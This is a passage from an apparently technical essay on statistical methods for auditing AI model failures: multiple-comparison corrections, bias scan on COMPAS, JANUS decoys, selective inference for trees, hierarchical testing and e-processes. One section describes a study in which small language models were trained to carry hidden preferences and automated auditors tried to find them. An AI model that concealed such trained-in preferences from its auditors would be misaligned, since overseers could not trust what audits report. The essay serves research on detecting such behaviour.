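How well this works depends on the order of the tests. In the usual version, a non-significant test at level $a$ reduces the wealth by $a/(1-a)$, so an initial wealth of 0.05 is enough for only two tests at the three-failure threshold. If an earlier version of the model had failed in two regions, the auditor could test those first and have a 72% chance of catching a failure in either one. An auditor with no such information would have to divide the wealth among all 64 regions, which amounts to a Bonferroni correction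 until the first discovery.

α-investing lets the auditor choose the next region in the light of earlier results, but the p-value for that region must still be valid, which in practice usually means new data. It also doesn't permit adding queries to one region until the result looks significant, a problem that e-processes address.

### Correcting for a million subgroups

When the data include many attributes, an auditor may want to search every combination of them. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) introduces bias scan, a method for models that predict the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower defaulting. It looks for the subgroup where the predictions are most clearly too high or too low.

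A subgroup in bias scan is any choice of one or more values for each attribute, for example "aged under 25 or over 60, and living in the north". Four attributes with five values each give $31^4$ subgroups, or about 920,000. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.00000005 for each. A region with 30 queries and an expected failure rate of 2% would need nine failures to meet that threshold, and the region with a 12% failure rate would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

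Bias scan scores a subgroup $S$ by comparing two explanations of the outcomes. Under the null hypothesis, the prediction $\hat p_i$ is right for everyone. Under the alternative, the true odds in $S$ are $q$ times the predicted odds. The score is the log of how much more likely the observed outcomes are under the alternative, using the value of $q$ that fits best:

$$\max_q \sum_{i\in S}\Big[\,y_i\ln q - \ln\big(1+(q-1)\,\hat p_i\big)\Big],$$

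where $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, if the predicted rate is 2% and there are four failures in 30 outputs, the best $q$ is about 7.5 and the score is 4.4. The score rises with both the size of the discrepancy and the amount of data, so a tiny subgroup with a freakish rate doesn't automatically win.

The search is fast because the score, for a fixed $q$, is a sum over individuals. An attribute value therefore belongs in the best subgroup exactly when the people with that value add a positive amount to the score. As $q$ changes, each value's contribution changes sign at no more than two points, so an attribute with $n$ values requires checking at most $2n-1$ combinations instead of $2^n-1$. The scan finds the best combination for one attribute while holding the others fixed, moves to another attribute, and repeats until the score stops improving. It can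 stop at a subgroup that isn't the best overall, so it's sensible to run it from several random starting points.

The highest score among 920,000 subgroups will be large even for a perfect model. To find out how large, Zhang and Neill simulate new outcomes as though every prediction were correct and rerun the whole search on the simulated data. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose highest score is at least as high as the real one. The permutation maximum test uses the same idea. Because the full search is rerun each time, the auditor doesn't have to count the subgroups or work out how they overlap.

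Zhang and Neill applied bias scan to COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,172 people. COMPAS underestimated the risk for defendants with more than five previous offences (60% were predicted to reoffend and 72% did) and overestimated it for those with none (38% were predicted to reoffend and 29% did). After adjusting the predictions for previous offences, they scanned again and found that the predicted risk for men under 25 was too low, with a p-value below 0.005.

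They also found that the predicted risk was too high for women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. In this group of 202, 21% reoffended, against a prediction of 38% (p = 0.035). I find this subgroup much less convincing, because it is hard to see why the predictions would be wrong for women who scored 6 but not for those who scored 5 or 7. The p-value is evidence that some subgroup has bad predictions, but it doesn't show that the scan set the subgroup's boundaries correctly. The p-value also seems to account for only one scan, although the researchers ran several.

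Zhang and Neill ran bias scan on half of each of various datasets and checked the subgroups it found against the other half. The subgroups were still biased in the same direction, but by less. One would expect this if the search favours subgroups that look biased by chance as well as ones that really are. The calibration corrects the p-value for the search but leaves the estimated size of the bias too large.

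In simulations, bias scan detected problems spread thinly over several related subgroups about 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for a regression that tested combinations of attributes separately. The regression did better when the problem was concentrated in a single combination of two or three attributes.

### Comparing a subgroup with its counterpart

Bias scan compares a subgroup's outcomes with the model's predictions, so it can miss a bias that shows up only when two groups are compared. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) extends bias scan to search within a protected class, such as Black defendants, for the subgroup that the model treats most differently from similar people outside the class.

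Their method, Conditional Bias Scan, first estimates what would happen to each member of the class if membership made no difference. To do this, it fits a model to people outside the class, giving more weight to those who resemble members in their other attributes. It then searches for the subgroup that departs most from these estimates. A permutation test compares that subgroup's score with the highest scores that arise when membership doesn't matter.

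For COMPAS, the scan found that the gap in false positives between Black and other defendants was most significant among men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 19% of others. For both sexes together, the figures were 42% and 20%, a slightly smaller gap that researchers already knew about. When Boxer and colleagues instead tested whether defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at the same rate, they found no significant bias against any subgroup of Black defendants.

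A correction for multiple comparisons can't resolve this disagreement, because each scan tests a different null hypothesis. In one simulation, the researchers gave a subgroup a higher true rate of the outcome and predictions that correctly reflected it. The scans that compared people with the same outcome still reported a bias. No correction would remove these reports, since the difference is real, but an auditor who only cares whether the predictions are accurate would consider them false alarms.

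Boxer and colleagues warn that the scan could also miss real biases if the estimates of what would happen without bias are poor during the permutation test. They add that permutation p-values tend to be conservative in any case.

### JANUS and the use of decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) studies what happens when an auditor applies a correction and then checks the surviving findings on separate data. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test inputs, such as whether a question is long. For each property, JANUS calculates the "lift", which is the model's error rate on inputs with the property minus its error rate on inputs without it.

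JANUS estimates how large a lift can arise by chance by making decoys. A decoy is a real property whose yes/no labels someone has shuffled among the inputs, so that it describes nothing but applies to the same number of inputs as before. If $L$ is the number of real properties and $K$ the number of decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))},$$

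where $D(\tau)$ and $R(\tau)$ are the numbers of decoys and real properties with a lift of at least $\tau$ in either direction. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

All of this happens on a discovery set containing about half of the inputs. JANUS then checks each passing property on the holdout set and confirms it only if the error rate is higher in the same group as before, the difference is at least 10 percentage points, and both groups have enough inputs.

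The researchers first tried JANUS on a task where they knew what it should find. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 documents containing linked tables and asked it for a renewal code. Some questions required one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others required three, through a vendor and a subsidiary. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly.

JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. One was a long chain of lookups. The error rate was 65% on questions with long chains and 7.5% on the others. Four more were combinations that included a long chain, so these five are really one finding. The sixth was that errors were less common when the necessary rows were near the ends of the tables (22.5% against 50%). The researchers treat this last result as specific to the experiment.

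They then ran the same model on samples from two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, it got 84 of 150 right. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, it got 56 of 115 right. JANUS confirmed nothing on either. SliceLine, which searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, did produce candidates, including a group of LongBench questions with a 93% error rate.

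A separate analysis of LongBench, with 34 properties, suggests why the two disagree. Twenty of the properties had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but only one of these had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. Its p-value was 0.008, which rises to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and its lift fell from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set. An auditor who reported every lift of at least 10 points would have had 20 findings, most of which could easily be noise.

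### How often JANUS is wrong

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues kept the properties fixed and shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that anything JANUS found was false. They tested Benjamini–Hochberg the same way, also at 10% and with the same holdout check. To measure power, they simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property, present in half the inputs, raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%.

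| Audit | Properties tested | Confirmed by JANUS | Chance of confirming anything false, Benjamini–Hochberg | Chance of confirming anything false, JANUS | Chance that JANUS confirms a 15-point difference | Difference needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 6 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 0 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 0 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

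JANUS made more false reports than Benjamini–Hochberg in every setting. The gap on LongBench was wider before the holdout check, when JANUS had a 23% chance of making any false discovery, against 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The small number of decoys explains most of this. Suppose only one of the 41 properties stands out. With 100 decoys, a single decoy above the threshold would put the estimated share of false findings at 41%, so the property passes only if its lift beats every decoy's. If all 141 lifts were pure chance and equally likely to be the largest, one of the 41 properties would come first 29% of the time, which is close to the observed 23%. Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the chance of any false discovery from about 23% to 10%, and the chance of a false confirmation from 8.4% to 3.7%.

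Decoys have no clear advantage when an exact test is available. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six properties as JANUS in the linked tables and none in the benchmarks, with fewer false reports under shuffling, and the researchers don't claim that JANUS is better. Stricter rules selected fewer properties. The permutation maximum test selected three, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected two. Testing each property separately at 5% with no correction selected four, fewer than Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold rises with the number of findings. With six findings among ten properties, it accepts p-values up to 0.06.

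The low power is the more important result. JANUS would usually miss a property that raised the error rate from 40% to 55%, so finding nothing on the two benchmarks is only weak evidence against differences of that size. The correction isn't the main reason for the low power. An uncorrected test on all 160 questions would detect a 15-point difference only about half the time, because the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. Splitting the data, correcting for ten properties and requiring a confirmed difference of at least 10 points together reduce the chance of detection to 9%.

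The last requirement, a minimum observed difference of 10 points, also limits how much more data can help. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the observed difference on the holdout set will fall below the minimum about half the time, however many inputs there are. If the true difference is smaller, it becomes less likely to pass as the sample grows. This is reasonable if the auditor doesn't care about small differences, but they should choose the minimum with that in mind.

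These power figures wouldn't apply directly to the audit of 64 regions. An error rate near 40% produces much noisier results than one near 2%, which makes a 10-point rise harder to detect. But each property in the simulation covered half the inputs, whereas a holdout set of 80 would contain only one or two inputs from a region that covers 1.6% of them.

### Running an automated auditor many times

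Comparisons are harder to count when a language model conducts the audit, because it may pursue dozens of hypotheses in a conversation and report only one. A developer might then repeat the audit many times and treat the audited model as biased if any run reports a bias, which makes the runs themselves multiple comparisons.

For example, in *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. They then had automated auditors look for an unspecified preference in 30 separate sessions per model. The most common false conclusion was that the model favoured nuclear energy, which nobody had trained it to do. Auditors reached this conclusion in roughly 25% of sessions across both models, and in about 60% of those sessions it was their only conclusion.

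If each session has a 25% chance of producing this finding, at least one of 30 independent sessions will almost certainly produce it. Talaei and colleagues therefore report the share of sessions that identify the same preference, rather than flagging a model after any positive session, because a real bias should recur.

Requiring a finding to recur across sessions helps rule out one-off mistakes, but it isn't enough here. Before the researchers applied their method for amplifying hidden biases, one of the auditors identified the Fanta preference in 33% of sessions and the owl preference in 37%. In 30 sessions, that is 10 or 11 correct findings, against seven or eight that mention nuclear energy. A developer who didn't already know the right answer could hardly tell from these counts which finding was correct.

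The corrections described above would not fix this either. They assume that the auditor knows what results to expect when nothing is wrong, or can recreate those results by shuffling. An automated auditor may tend to reach a particular conclusion, and repeating the audit reproduces that tendency. One auditor's instructions also stated that the model had a hidden bias, which may have encouraged it to report something. It would be better to run the same auditor the same number of times on the model from before the suspicious training and compare the results. If nuclear energy came up in a quarter of those sessions too, the finding would come from the auditor or the original model rather than the training.

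### Do exploratory audits need correction?

An auditor might argue that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't matter at the exploratory stage, because the aim is to produce leads and a missed failure can be much more harmful than an hour spent on a false lead. The number of tests to correct for is also somewhat arbitrary. The auditor could count the 64 regions in this audit, the 960 combinations of region, scoring rule and model, or every test the team has run this year.

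I think this argument is mostly right for audits where new queries are available. Suppose the auditor flags every region with three or more failures and makes 100 new queries in each. The auditor would flag about two regions on average, adding roughly 210 queries to the original 1,920. The auditor then ignores the first 30 results from each flagged region and corrects only for the number of flagged regions. This would flag and confirm the failing region 70% of the time, with less than a 2% chance of confirming a sound one. Correcting for all 64 tests at the start would require over 4,300 queries to match that performance.

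But this works only because the auditor applies a correction before reporting anything. Without the follow-up, about two thirds of the flagged regions would be false alarms, and a reader who saw one in a report couldn't tell how many others the auditor had examined. Labelling the findings "exploratory" doesn't help much when a customer or regulator has to decide what to do about a specific claim, such as that a model fails on legal questions in Spanish.

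Whether a correction is needed also depends on what the auditor claims. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon, that single output proves that it can do so, and no correction is necessary however many prompts the auditor tried. But if the auditor claims that the chatbot does so more often in one language than in others, that is a claim about rates, and readers can't judge it without knowing how many languages the auditor compared.

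The exploratory argument is weakest when no new data are available. An auditor with 115 benchmark questions and no way to get more can't test a suspect region on fresh inputs. They must either set some questions aside before searching, which leaves fewer for the search, or use a test that accounts for how they chose the region.

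## How can a region be tested on the data that picked it out?

A region that a search picks out usually looks worse than it is, and standard significance tests don't allow for this. The two main ways to correct for it are to test the region on new outputs, or to use a test that compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same region. A third method, hierarchical testing, controls false reports across a tree of regions, but it can miss a small failing region. If the auditor can still query the model, new outputs are usually the best choice, because every new query can go to the suspect region.

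### Why the best split of pure noise looks significant

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 200 outputs, and the auditor has recorded 20 yes/no attributes, each true of half the inputs and unrelated to the failures. For any one attribute, the 40 failures should split about evenly, but a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 happens by chance about 5% of the time. A 26 to 14 split is significant under a standard Z-test (p = 0.034).

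But the auditor tests the attribute with the largest difference. If the 20 attributes are unrelated to each other, then in about 65% of audits at least one will divide the failures 26 to 14 or more unevenly. The auditor would then report failure rates of 26% and 14% for two groups that both really fail 20% of the time.

The problem is worse with numerical attributes, because a tree can split each one at many points. Nakamura (2026), in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes*, simulated pass/fail data with ten numerical predictors, none of them related to the outcome. With 400 observations and at least 20 on each side of a split, CART had 3,610 possible first splits. The split it chose was significant at the 5% level under an ordinary test in 96% to 99% of datasets.

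A Bonferroni correction for 3,610 splits would be valid but very conservative, because neighbouring cuts produce almost identical groups. Lower in the tree, the list of possible splits also depends on the splits chosen higher up.

### Drawing the tree on one sample and testing it on another

The simplest remedy is to find the region with one set of data and test it on another. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) calls a tree "honest" if one sample determines the regions and another estimates what happens inside them. The paper is about how the effect of a treatment varies between groups of people, but the same reasoning applies to failure rates. A tree tends to put extreme results together in one leaf, so the leaf's average is more extreme than it would be in an independent sample. The second sample played no part in drawing the leaf, so the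 auditor can analyse it as though the leaf had been chosen in advance. The JANUS holdout check relies on the same principle.

Splitting the sample leaves less data both for finding regions and for testing them. Athey and Imbens recover some of this loss with a rule for growing the tree that penalises small leaves, because estimates made there from the second, independent sample would be noisy. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) mentions the common criticism that sample splitting "wastes" half the data, but reports that forests of honest trees can still predict more accurately than standard forests.

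Honest sample splitting doesn't guarantee that a leaf contains enough data to test. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studies trees when the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The splits then reflect only noise, and CART often cuts close to the edge of a region, leaving very few observations on one side. Estimates in these small leaves can stay poor even as the dataset grows, although the tree's average accuracy looks good. Sample splitting barely helps, because a leaf that is tiny in one half of the data is usually tiny in the other. A minimum leaf size does help, but it also prevents the tree from isolating small regions where the effect really is different.

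An auditor who can make new queries can avoid this problem. Suppose the auditor of the 64 regions already has 1,920 randomly drawn outputs, searches half of them and correctly picks out the failing region. The other 960 outputs include only about 15 from that region. Two failures among those 15 would be significant at the 5% level, and the region would produce at least that many 55% of the time. If the auditor made 100 new queries in the suspect region, significance would require six failures, and the region would produce at least that many 98% of the time. The new queries would also require about a tenth as many outputs as the 960 held back for the first test.

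### Comparing the result only with datasets that give the same split

Selective inference lets the auditor find a region and test it on the same data. It measures how surprising the result is among datasets that would have led to the same comparison, rather than among all possible datasets. *Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2022) develops such a test for CART trees with numerical outcomes, such as helpfulness scores.

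After CART splits a region in two, the method varies the difference between the two parts' average outcomes, keeps everything else in the data fixed, and works out which differences would still have led CART to produce the same two parts. In one of the researchers' examples, these were differences between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. Differences near zero are excluded because CART would have chosen a different split. Very large ones can also be excluded, because they would have changed the splits higher up the tree.

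The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that it falls in this set and that the true difference is zero. In the ordinary test, much of the probability lies near zero, so a moderate difference can give a small p-value. The selective test excludes values near zero, so the observed difference has to be large even compared with others that would also have led to the region being selected.

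Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets with 200 observations and ten predictors. At the second level of the tree, ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two sibling regions contained the true value only 41% of the time, while the selective intervals contained it 95% of the time. The researchers also fitted the tree to half of the data and tested on the other half. With less data to learn from, the tree found fewer of the true splits, so fewer were confirmed.

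However, the selective intervals could be extremely wide. This happened mostly when the true differences were small and the tree was unstable, so that a slight change in the data would have produced different regions. When a split is chosen by only a narrow margin over the alternatives, the observed difference provides little information about the true difference.

The method can change the conclusions of a real analysis. Neufeld and colleagues reanalysed a study of calorie intake in which CART first split people at a hunger score of 1.8. The selective p-value for this split was 0.44, while another tree method, CTree, chose the same split with a p-value below 0.001. CTree was testing for a linear relationship between hunger and calories, which seems to exist. The selective test found no strong evidence that average intake differed between people on either side of 1.8. An auditor who wants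 to report a particular region needs the selective test.

Tree-Values assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with a known spread. It still worked approximately in some simulations that broke these assumptions, but pass/fail results with few failures are far from bell-shaped.

### An exact test for passes and failures

Nakamura's test counts arrangements of failures instead of using a bell curve. The null hypothesis is that every input in the parent region has the same probability of failure. If so, then for a given number of failures in the parent, every way of distributing them among its inputs is equally likely. The test keeps only the arrangements for which CART would have made the same split and the same splits above it. It then checks how unusual the real division of failures is among those arrangements.

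Suppose an auditor sorts ten prompts by length and finds that the model failed on only the three longest. CART can cut between any two neighbouring prompts, and it separates these three from the other seven. There are 120 ways to place three failures among ten prompts, and only one puts them all on the three longest. If the auditor had planned this comparison before seeing the results, the p-value would be 2/120, or 1.7%. This doubles the 1/120 probability because the difference could have gone in either direction.

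But CART would choose this cut for only 15 of the 120 arrangements (with ties going to the shorter length). The observed arrangement is the most extreme of those 15 in its direction, so the selective p-value is 2/15, or 13%. The difference in failure rates is no longer significant, even though it is as large as possible.

Listing every arrangement soon becomes impractical, so Nakamura samples them. The procedure swaps a random failure with a random pass and keeps the swap only if CART would still make the same splits. After 100 attempted swaps, it starts 199 separate runs of 100 attempts each from the arrangement it has reached. Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement is exchangeable with the 199 end points, so the auditor can base the test on its rank among them. The test is valid even if the swaps can't reach every permitted arrangement, though it may then have less power.

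Ties are common because failure counts are whole numbers. The cautious version of the test counts every tied arrangement as evidence against the finding. On pure noise, it rejected the null hypothesis in 0.3% to 2.8% of tests, well below the permitted 5%. On the same noise, a second version that breaks ties at random rejected it in 4% to 6% of tests, and the ordinary test rejected it in 35% to 99%.

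To measure power, Nakamura simulated datasets of 200 or 400 observations with ten predictors and grew trees to a depth of three. One quarter of the inputs had an average failure rate of 30%, and the rest had rates of 60% or 75%. In the easiest setting, half of the inputs in that quarter failed 10% of the time and the other half 50%, a difference of 0.4. CART could divide the quarter only after isolating it with two suitable splits. The table shows how often CART isolated the quarter at one position in the tree, which Nakamura specified in advance, and how often the random tie-breaking version then rejected the null hypothesis.

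| Observations | Predictors | Reached the target | Rejected, if reached | Reached and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Independent | 15% | 28% | 4% |
| 200 | Correlated | 8% | 16% | 1% |
| 400 | Independent | 29% | 71% | 21% |
| 400 | Correlated | 21% | 51% | 11% |

With 400 observations, the test therefore gave a significant result in 51% to 71% of the datasets where CART had reached the target, but only 11% to 21% of all datasets produced both the target and a significant result. An auditor who saw only the first pair of figures would badly overestimate the chance of finding a failure in a new audit. The target region contained about 100 of the 400 observations on average, which also helps explain why smaller differences were hard to detect. At a difference of 0.2, the test rejected only 8% to 10% of the time even when CART had reached the target. Using five times as much computation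 changed almost nothing in the one setting where Nakamura tried it.

The 5% guarantee applies to each split separately. A tree of depth three can have seven splits, so an auditor who tests them all would also need a correction such as Bonferroni, which would further reduce power. The guarantee fails if the auditor prunes the tree using the results, or tests only the split that looks most interesting, unless the calculation accounts for that choice too.

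A significant result is evidence that the failure rate varies somewhere within the parent region. It shows that the two parts have different average failure rates only if the rate is constant within each part, which an auditor can rarely assume.

### Testing a child only after its parent

Hierarchical testing mainly controls the number of false reports across a tree of nested groups. The tree must not depend on the outcomes used for testing, so it can be based on the content of the questions or on a separate batch of outputs, for example. The auditor starts with the largest group and tests a smaller group only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the one that contains it.

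Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*, explain and improve a procedure of this kind by Nicolai Meinshausen. In a balanced tree with two branches at each split, the auditor tests the whole input distribution at 5%. If that test is significant, each half gets 2.5%, and if one of the halves is significant, each of its quarters gets 1.25%. The allowance for a group is its share of the smallest regions, multiplied by 5%:

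$$\alpha_H = \alpha \cdot \frac{L_H}{L},$$

where $L_H$ is the number of smallest regions inside group $H$ and $L$ is the total number. Each parent's null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong anywhere inside it, so rejecting it is correct whenever it contains a failing region. The first false report must therefore come from a group in which nothing is wrong. The largest such groups don't overlap, so their allowances can't add up to more than 5%.

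According to *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019), an advantage of hierarchical testing is that the data determine how deep the testing goes. An auditor who can show that something is wrong with a model's answers to legal questions, but not which kind of legal question is affected, can still make the broader claim.

This method is much less attractive for finding a small failing region. Each of the 64 regions would get an allowance of 0.05/64, which is exactly the Bonferroni threshold, and the auditor would first have to find significant results in every larger group containing the region. Goeman and Solari describe a refinement that doubles the allowance at the bottom of the tree. If the auditor has correctly rejected the null hypothesis for a pair of regions, at least one of them must be failing, so at most one can be falsely reported. With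 30 queries per region, the auditor would still need five failures in a region to report it, even with the doubled allowance.

The earlier tests can easily miss a failing region because averaging over a larger group dilutes its failures. A test of the overall failure rate would detect the 12% region only about 10% of the time, so an auditor who began with that test would report the region in at most about 10% of audits, compared with 29% using Bonferroni alone. The auditor could test each larger group by its worst region instead of its average. A region with five failures would then pass at every level, but the auditor would still report the 12% region in only 29% of audits, the same as with Bonferroni alone.

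Wilson (2026), in *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling*, gives an example in which a treatment harms a quarter of people, with an effect of −1.0, and helps another quarter, with an effect of +1.2. If a tree first groups these two quarters together, the average effect in that group is only +0.1, and an auditor who stops there will miss the harm.

Wilson's "trickle down" procedure lets testing continue below a group whose test isn't significant. It builds the tree from half of the data and tests it on the other half. Each test uses only part of the false-report allowance it receives. Suppose a group has an allowance of 5% and its test uses half of that. The tests below it receive the full 5% if the result is significant and the remaining 2.5% if it isn't. When the group's null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false report is at most 2.5% from its own test plus 2.5% from everything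 below. When the null hypothesis is false, rejecting it isn't an error, so the full 5% is still available for the tests below.

Wilson's tree also includes tests of whether the two sides of each split differ, and these count as separate claims. The table shows the average number of true claims each method confirmed in simulations with 4,000 people and effects 45% as large as those above.

| Method | Top of the tree (2 true claims) | Next level (4 true claims) | Smallest groups (4 true claims) |
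|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | 1.30 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Trickle down | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Bonferroni | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

The strict hierarchy did best at the top but confirmed almost nothing about the smallest groups. Trickle down did almost as well at the top and far better below. Bonferroni did best for the smallest groups, although Wilson points out that it would do much worse in deeper trees with many more tests. Wilson considers claims near the top more important, which makes sense for deciding whether to offer a treatment at all. For an auditor looking for a localised failure, claims lower down matter more, so the auditor could reasonably skip the upper levels.

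Other versions control the false discovery rate. The one in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) also tests a hypothesis only after rejecting its parent, so dilution can block it in the same way. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) considers cases where the p-values for a group of child hypotheses become available only after the investigator selects their parent. This would suit an auditor who wants to query only the branches that still look suspicious.

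### Fresh queries or selective inference?

Selective inference needs no new outputs, but it can't count the evidence that the search used to choose the region, and the remaining evidence may be weak. In Nakamura's easiest setting, the selective test confirmed the difference 71% of the time once CART had reached the target. If the split were in exactly the right place, about 50 new queries, 25 on each side, would distinguish failure rates of 10% and 50% about 80% of the time, and 100 would almost always be enough. A real tree would put the split slightly in the wrong place, making the difference smaller, but the auditor could compensate with more queries.

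New queries can't confirm a region that the search never isolated. Even a perfect follow-up test would have raised the share of successful audits in that setting only from 21% to 29%. An auditor with a limited query budget should therefore give the search enough queries before reserving any for confirmation.

Selective inference also requires an exact description of how the search works, because it depends on what the search would have done with different results. An auditor can give that description for CART with fixed settings, but doing so is practically impossible if someone read transcripts and followed a hunch, or if a language model proposed the topics. A test on new outputs is valid however the auditor found the region, as long as they fix the region's description, the number of queries and the test before seeing those outputs.

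The new inputs need to come from the same distribution within the region as the original inputs. If the search used customers' questions and the follow-up uses questions written by a language model, a change in the failure rate might only reflect the different wording. Selective inference avoids this problem, and it may be the only option if the developer has withdrawn the model or the auditor has only old logs. With old logs, the auditor could still split the sample, but a rare region might then have too few outputs in either half.

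## Can the auditor choose each query and stop at will, and still draw valid conclusions?

The auditor can do both if they measure evidence with an e-process instead of a p-value. An ordinary test on new outputs is valid only if the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid whichever region the auditor queries next and whenever they stop. Zhou and colleagues built their framework for adaptive audits on e-processes, and some of their simulated audits reached a conclusion after about 20 queries. However, the conclusion is only that the model falls short of the standard somewhere. To name the failing regions, an auditor has to keep a separate e-process for each one and demand much stronger evidence.

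### Why repeated looks at a p-value eventually reject

Suppose a model exactly meets its standard, and the auditor computes a p-value after every query, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the results follow a bell curve, the chance of a false rejection is about 37% within 100 queries and 53% within 1,000, and a false rejection is certain if there is no limit on queries.

This is because new data eventually outweigh the old. The first 100 results make up only 1% of the first 10,000, so the p-values at those two points are almost unrelated. Each hundredfold increase in the data therefore gives the auditor another, almost independent 5% chance of a false rejection, and the auditor can keep adding data indefinitely.

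Warnings about using interim results to decide when to stop sampling date back to the 1940s, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). One statistician called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher who later disavowed a well-known result recalled that checking along the way had seemed like a way to save money. Auditors who pay for each scored output have the same incentive.

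### Betting against the model

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a test statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is the sequential version. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis before each result, always reinvesting everything. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

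Suppose a model must pass at least 83% of the time, and the auditor bets that it passes only 50% of the time. Each result multiplies the auditor's wealth by the probability of that result at a 50% pass rate divided by its probability at an 83% pass rate. A pass multiplies the wealth by 0.50/0.83, or about 0.60, and a failure by 0.50/0.17, or about 2.94. If the true pass rate is 83%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if the pass rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

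The table shows the wealth over nine queries. The last column gives the p-value of an ordinary one-sided test for an auditor who had planned to stop at that query.

| Query | Result | Wealth | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Failure | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Failure | 5.21 | 0.077 |
| 4 | Pass | 3.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | Failure | 9.23 | 0.037 |
| 6 | Pass | 5.56 | 0.066 |
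| 7 | Failure | 16.4 | 0.019 |
| 8 | Pass | 9.85 | 0.033 |
| 9 | Failure | 29.0 | 0.010 |

An auditor watching the p-value would have stopped at the fifth query, although the sixth would have raised it back above 0.05. An auditor using the e-process stops at the ninth, when the wealth first exceeds 20.

The threshold of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. As *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states it, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$:

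$$P\left(\sup_t E_t \ge c\right) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, imagine a gambler who stops on reaching 20. Their average final wealth can't exceed the 1 unit they started with, so they can reach 20 at most one time in 20. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the Type I error to 5%, however often the auditor looks.

The same argument covers adaptive sampling. If every region meets the standard, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the auditor can use all earlier results to choose the next region. They only have to choose the region and the bet before seeing the new result.

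This freedom weakens the evidence the auditor can claim. A wealth of 29 is equivalent to a p-value of 1/29, or 3.4%, whereas an auditor who had planned to make nine queries could have claimed about 1%.

The size of the bet also matters. A bet on a 50% pass rate makes money in the long run only if the true rate is below about 68%. In a region that passes 75% of the time, well short of the standard, the auditor would tend to lose its stake. A bet on 75% would make money there, but typically only after about 150 queries, because the results look so similar to a sound region's.

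### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou and colleagues test two null hypotheses at once. The model's null is that every region of at least the minimum prevalence meets the standard:

$$H_0^{\text{mod}}:\; V(S) \ge q \;\text{ for every region } S \text{ with } \mu(S) \ge \epsilon.$$

Rejecting it means that the model has a failing region. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will find one. If $S_t$ is the region that the strategy selects for query $t$, the auditor's null is

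$$H_0^{\text{aud}}:\; \text{for some } \tau \le m,\; V(S_t) < q \;\text{ for all } t \ge \tau.$$

Under this null, the strategy settles on failing regions within its first $m$ queries and stays there. Rejecting it means that the model has passed the audit. In Cen and Alur's legal analogy, the model's null puts the burden of proof on the auditor, while the auditor's null puts it on whoever claims that the model has passed.

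The two nulls can't both be true, because a strategy can't settle on a failing region that doesn't exist. The auditor can therefore test each at 5% without a Bonferroni correction, and the chance of any false rejection is still at most 5%. But both nulls are false if the model has a failing region that the strategy doesn't find, and a verdict of "passed" is then technically correct but misleading.

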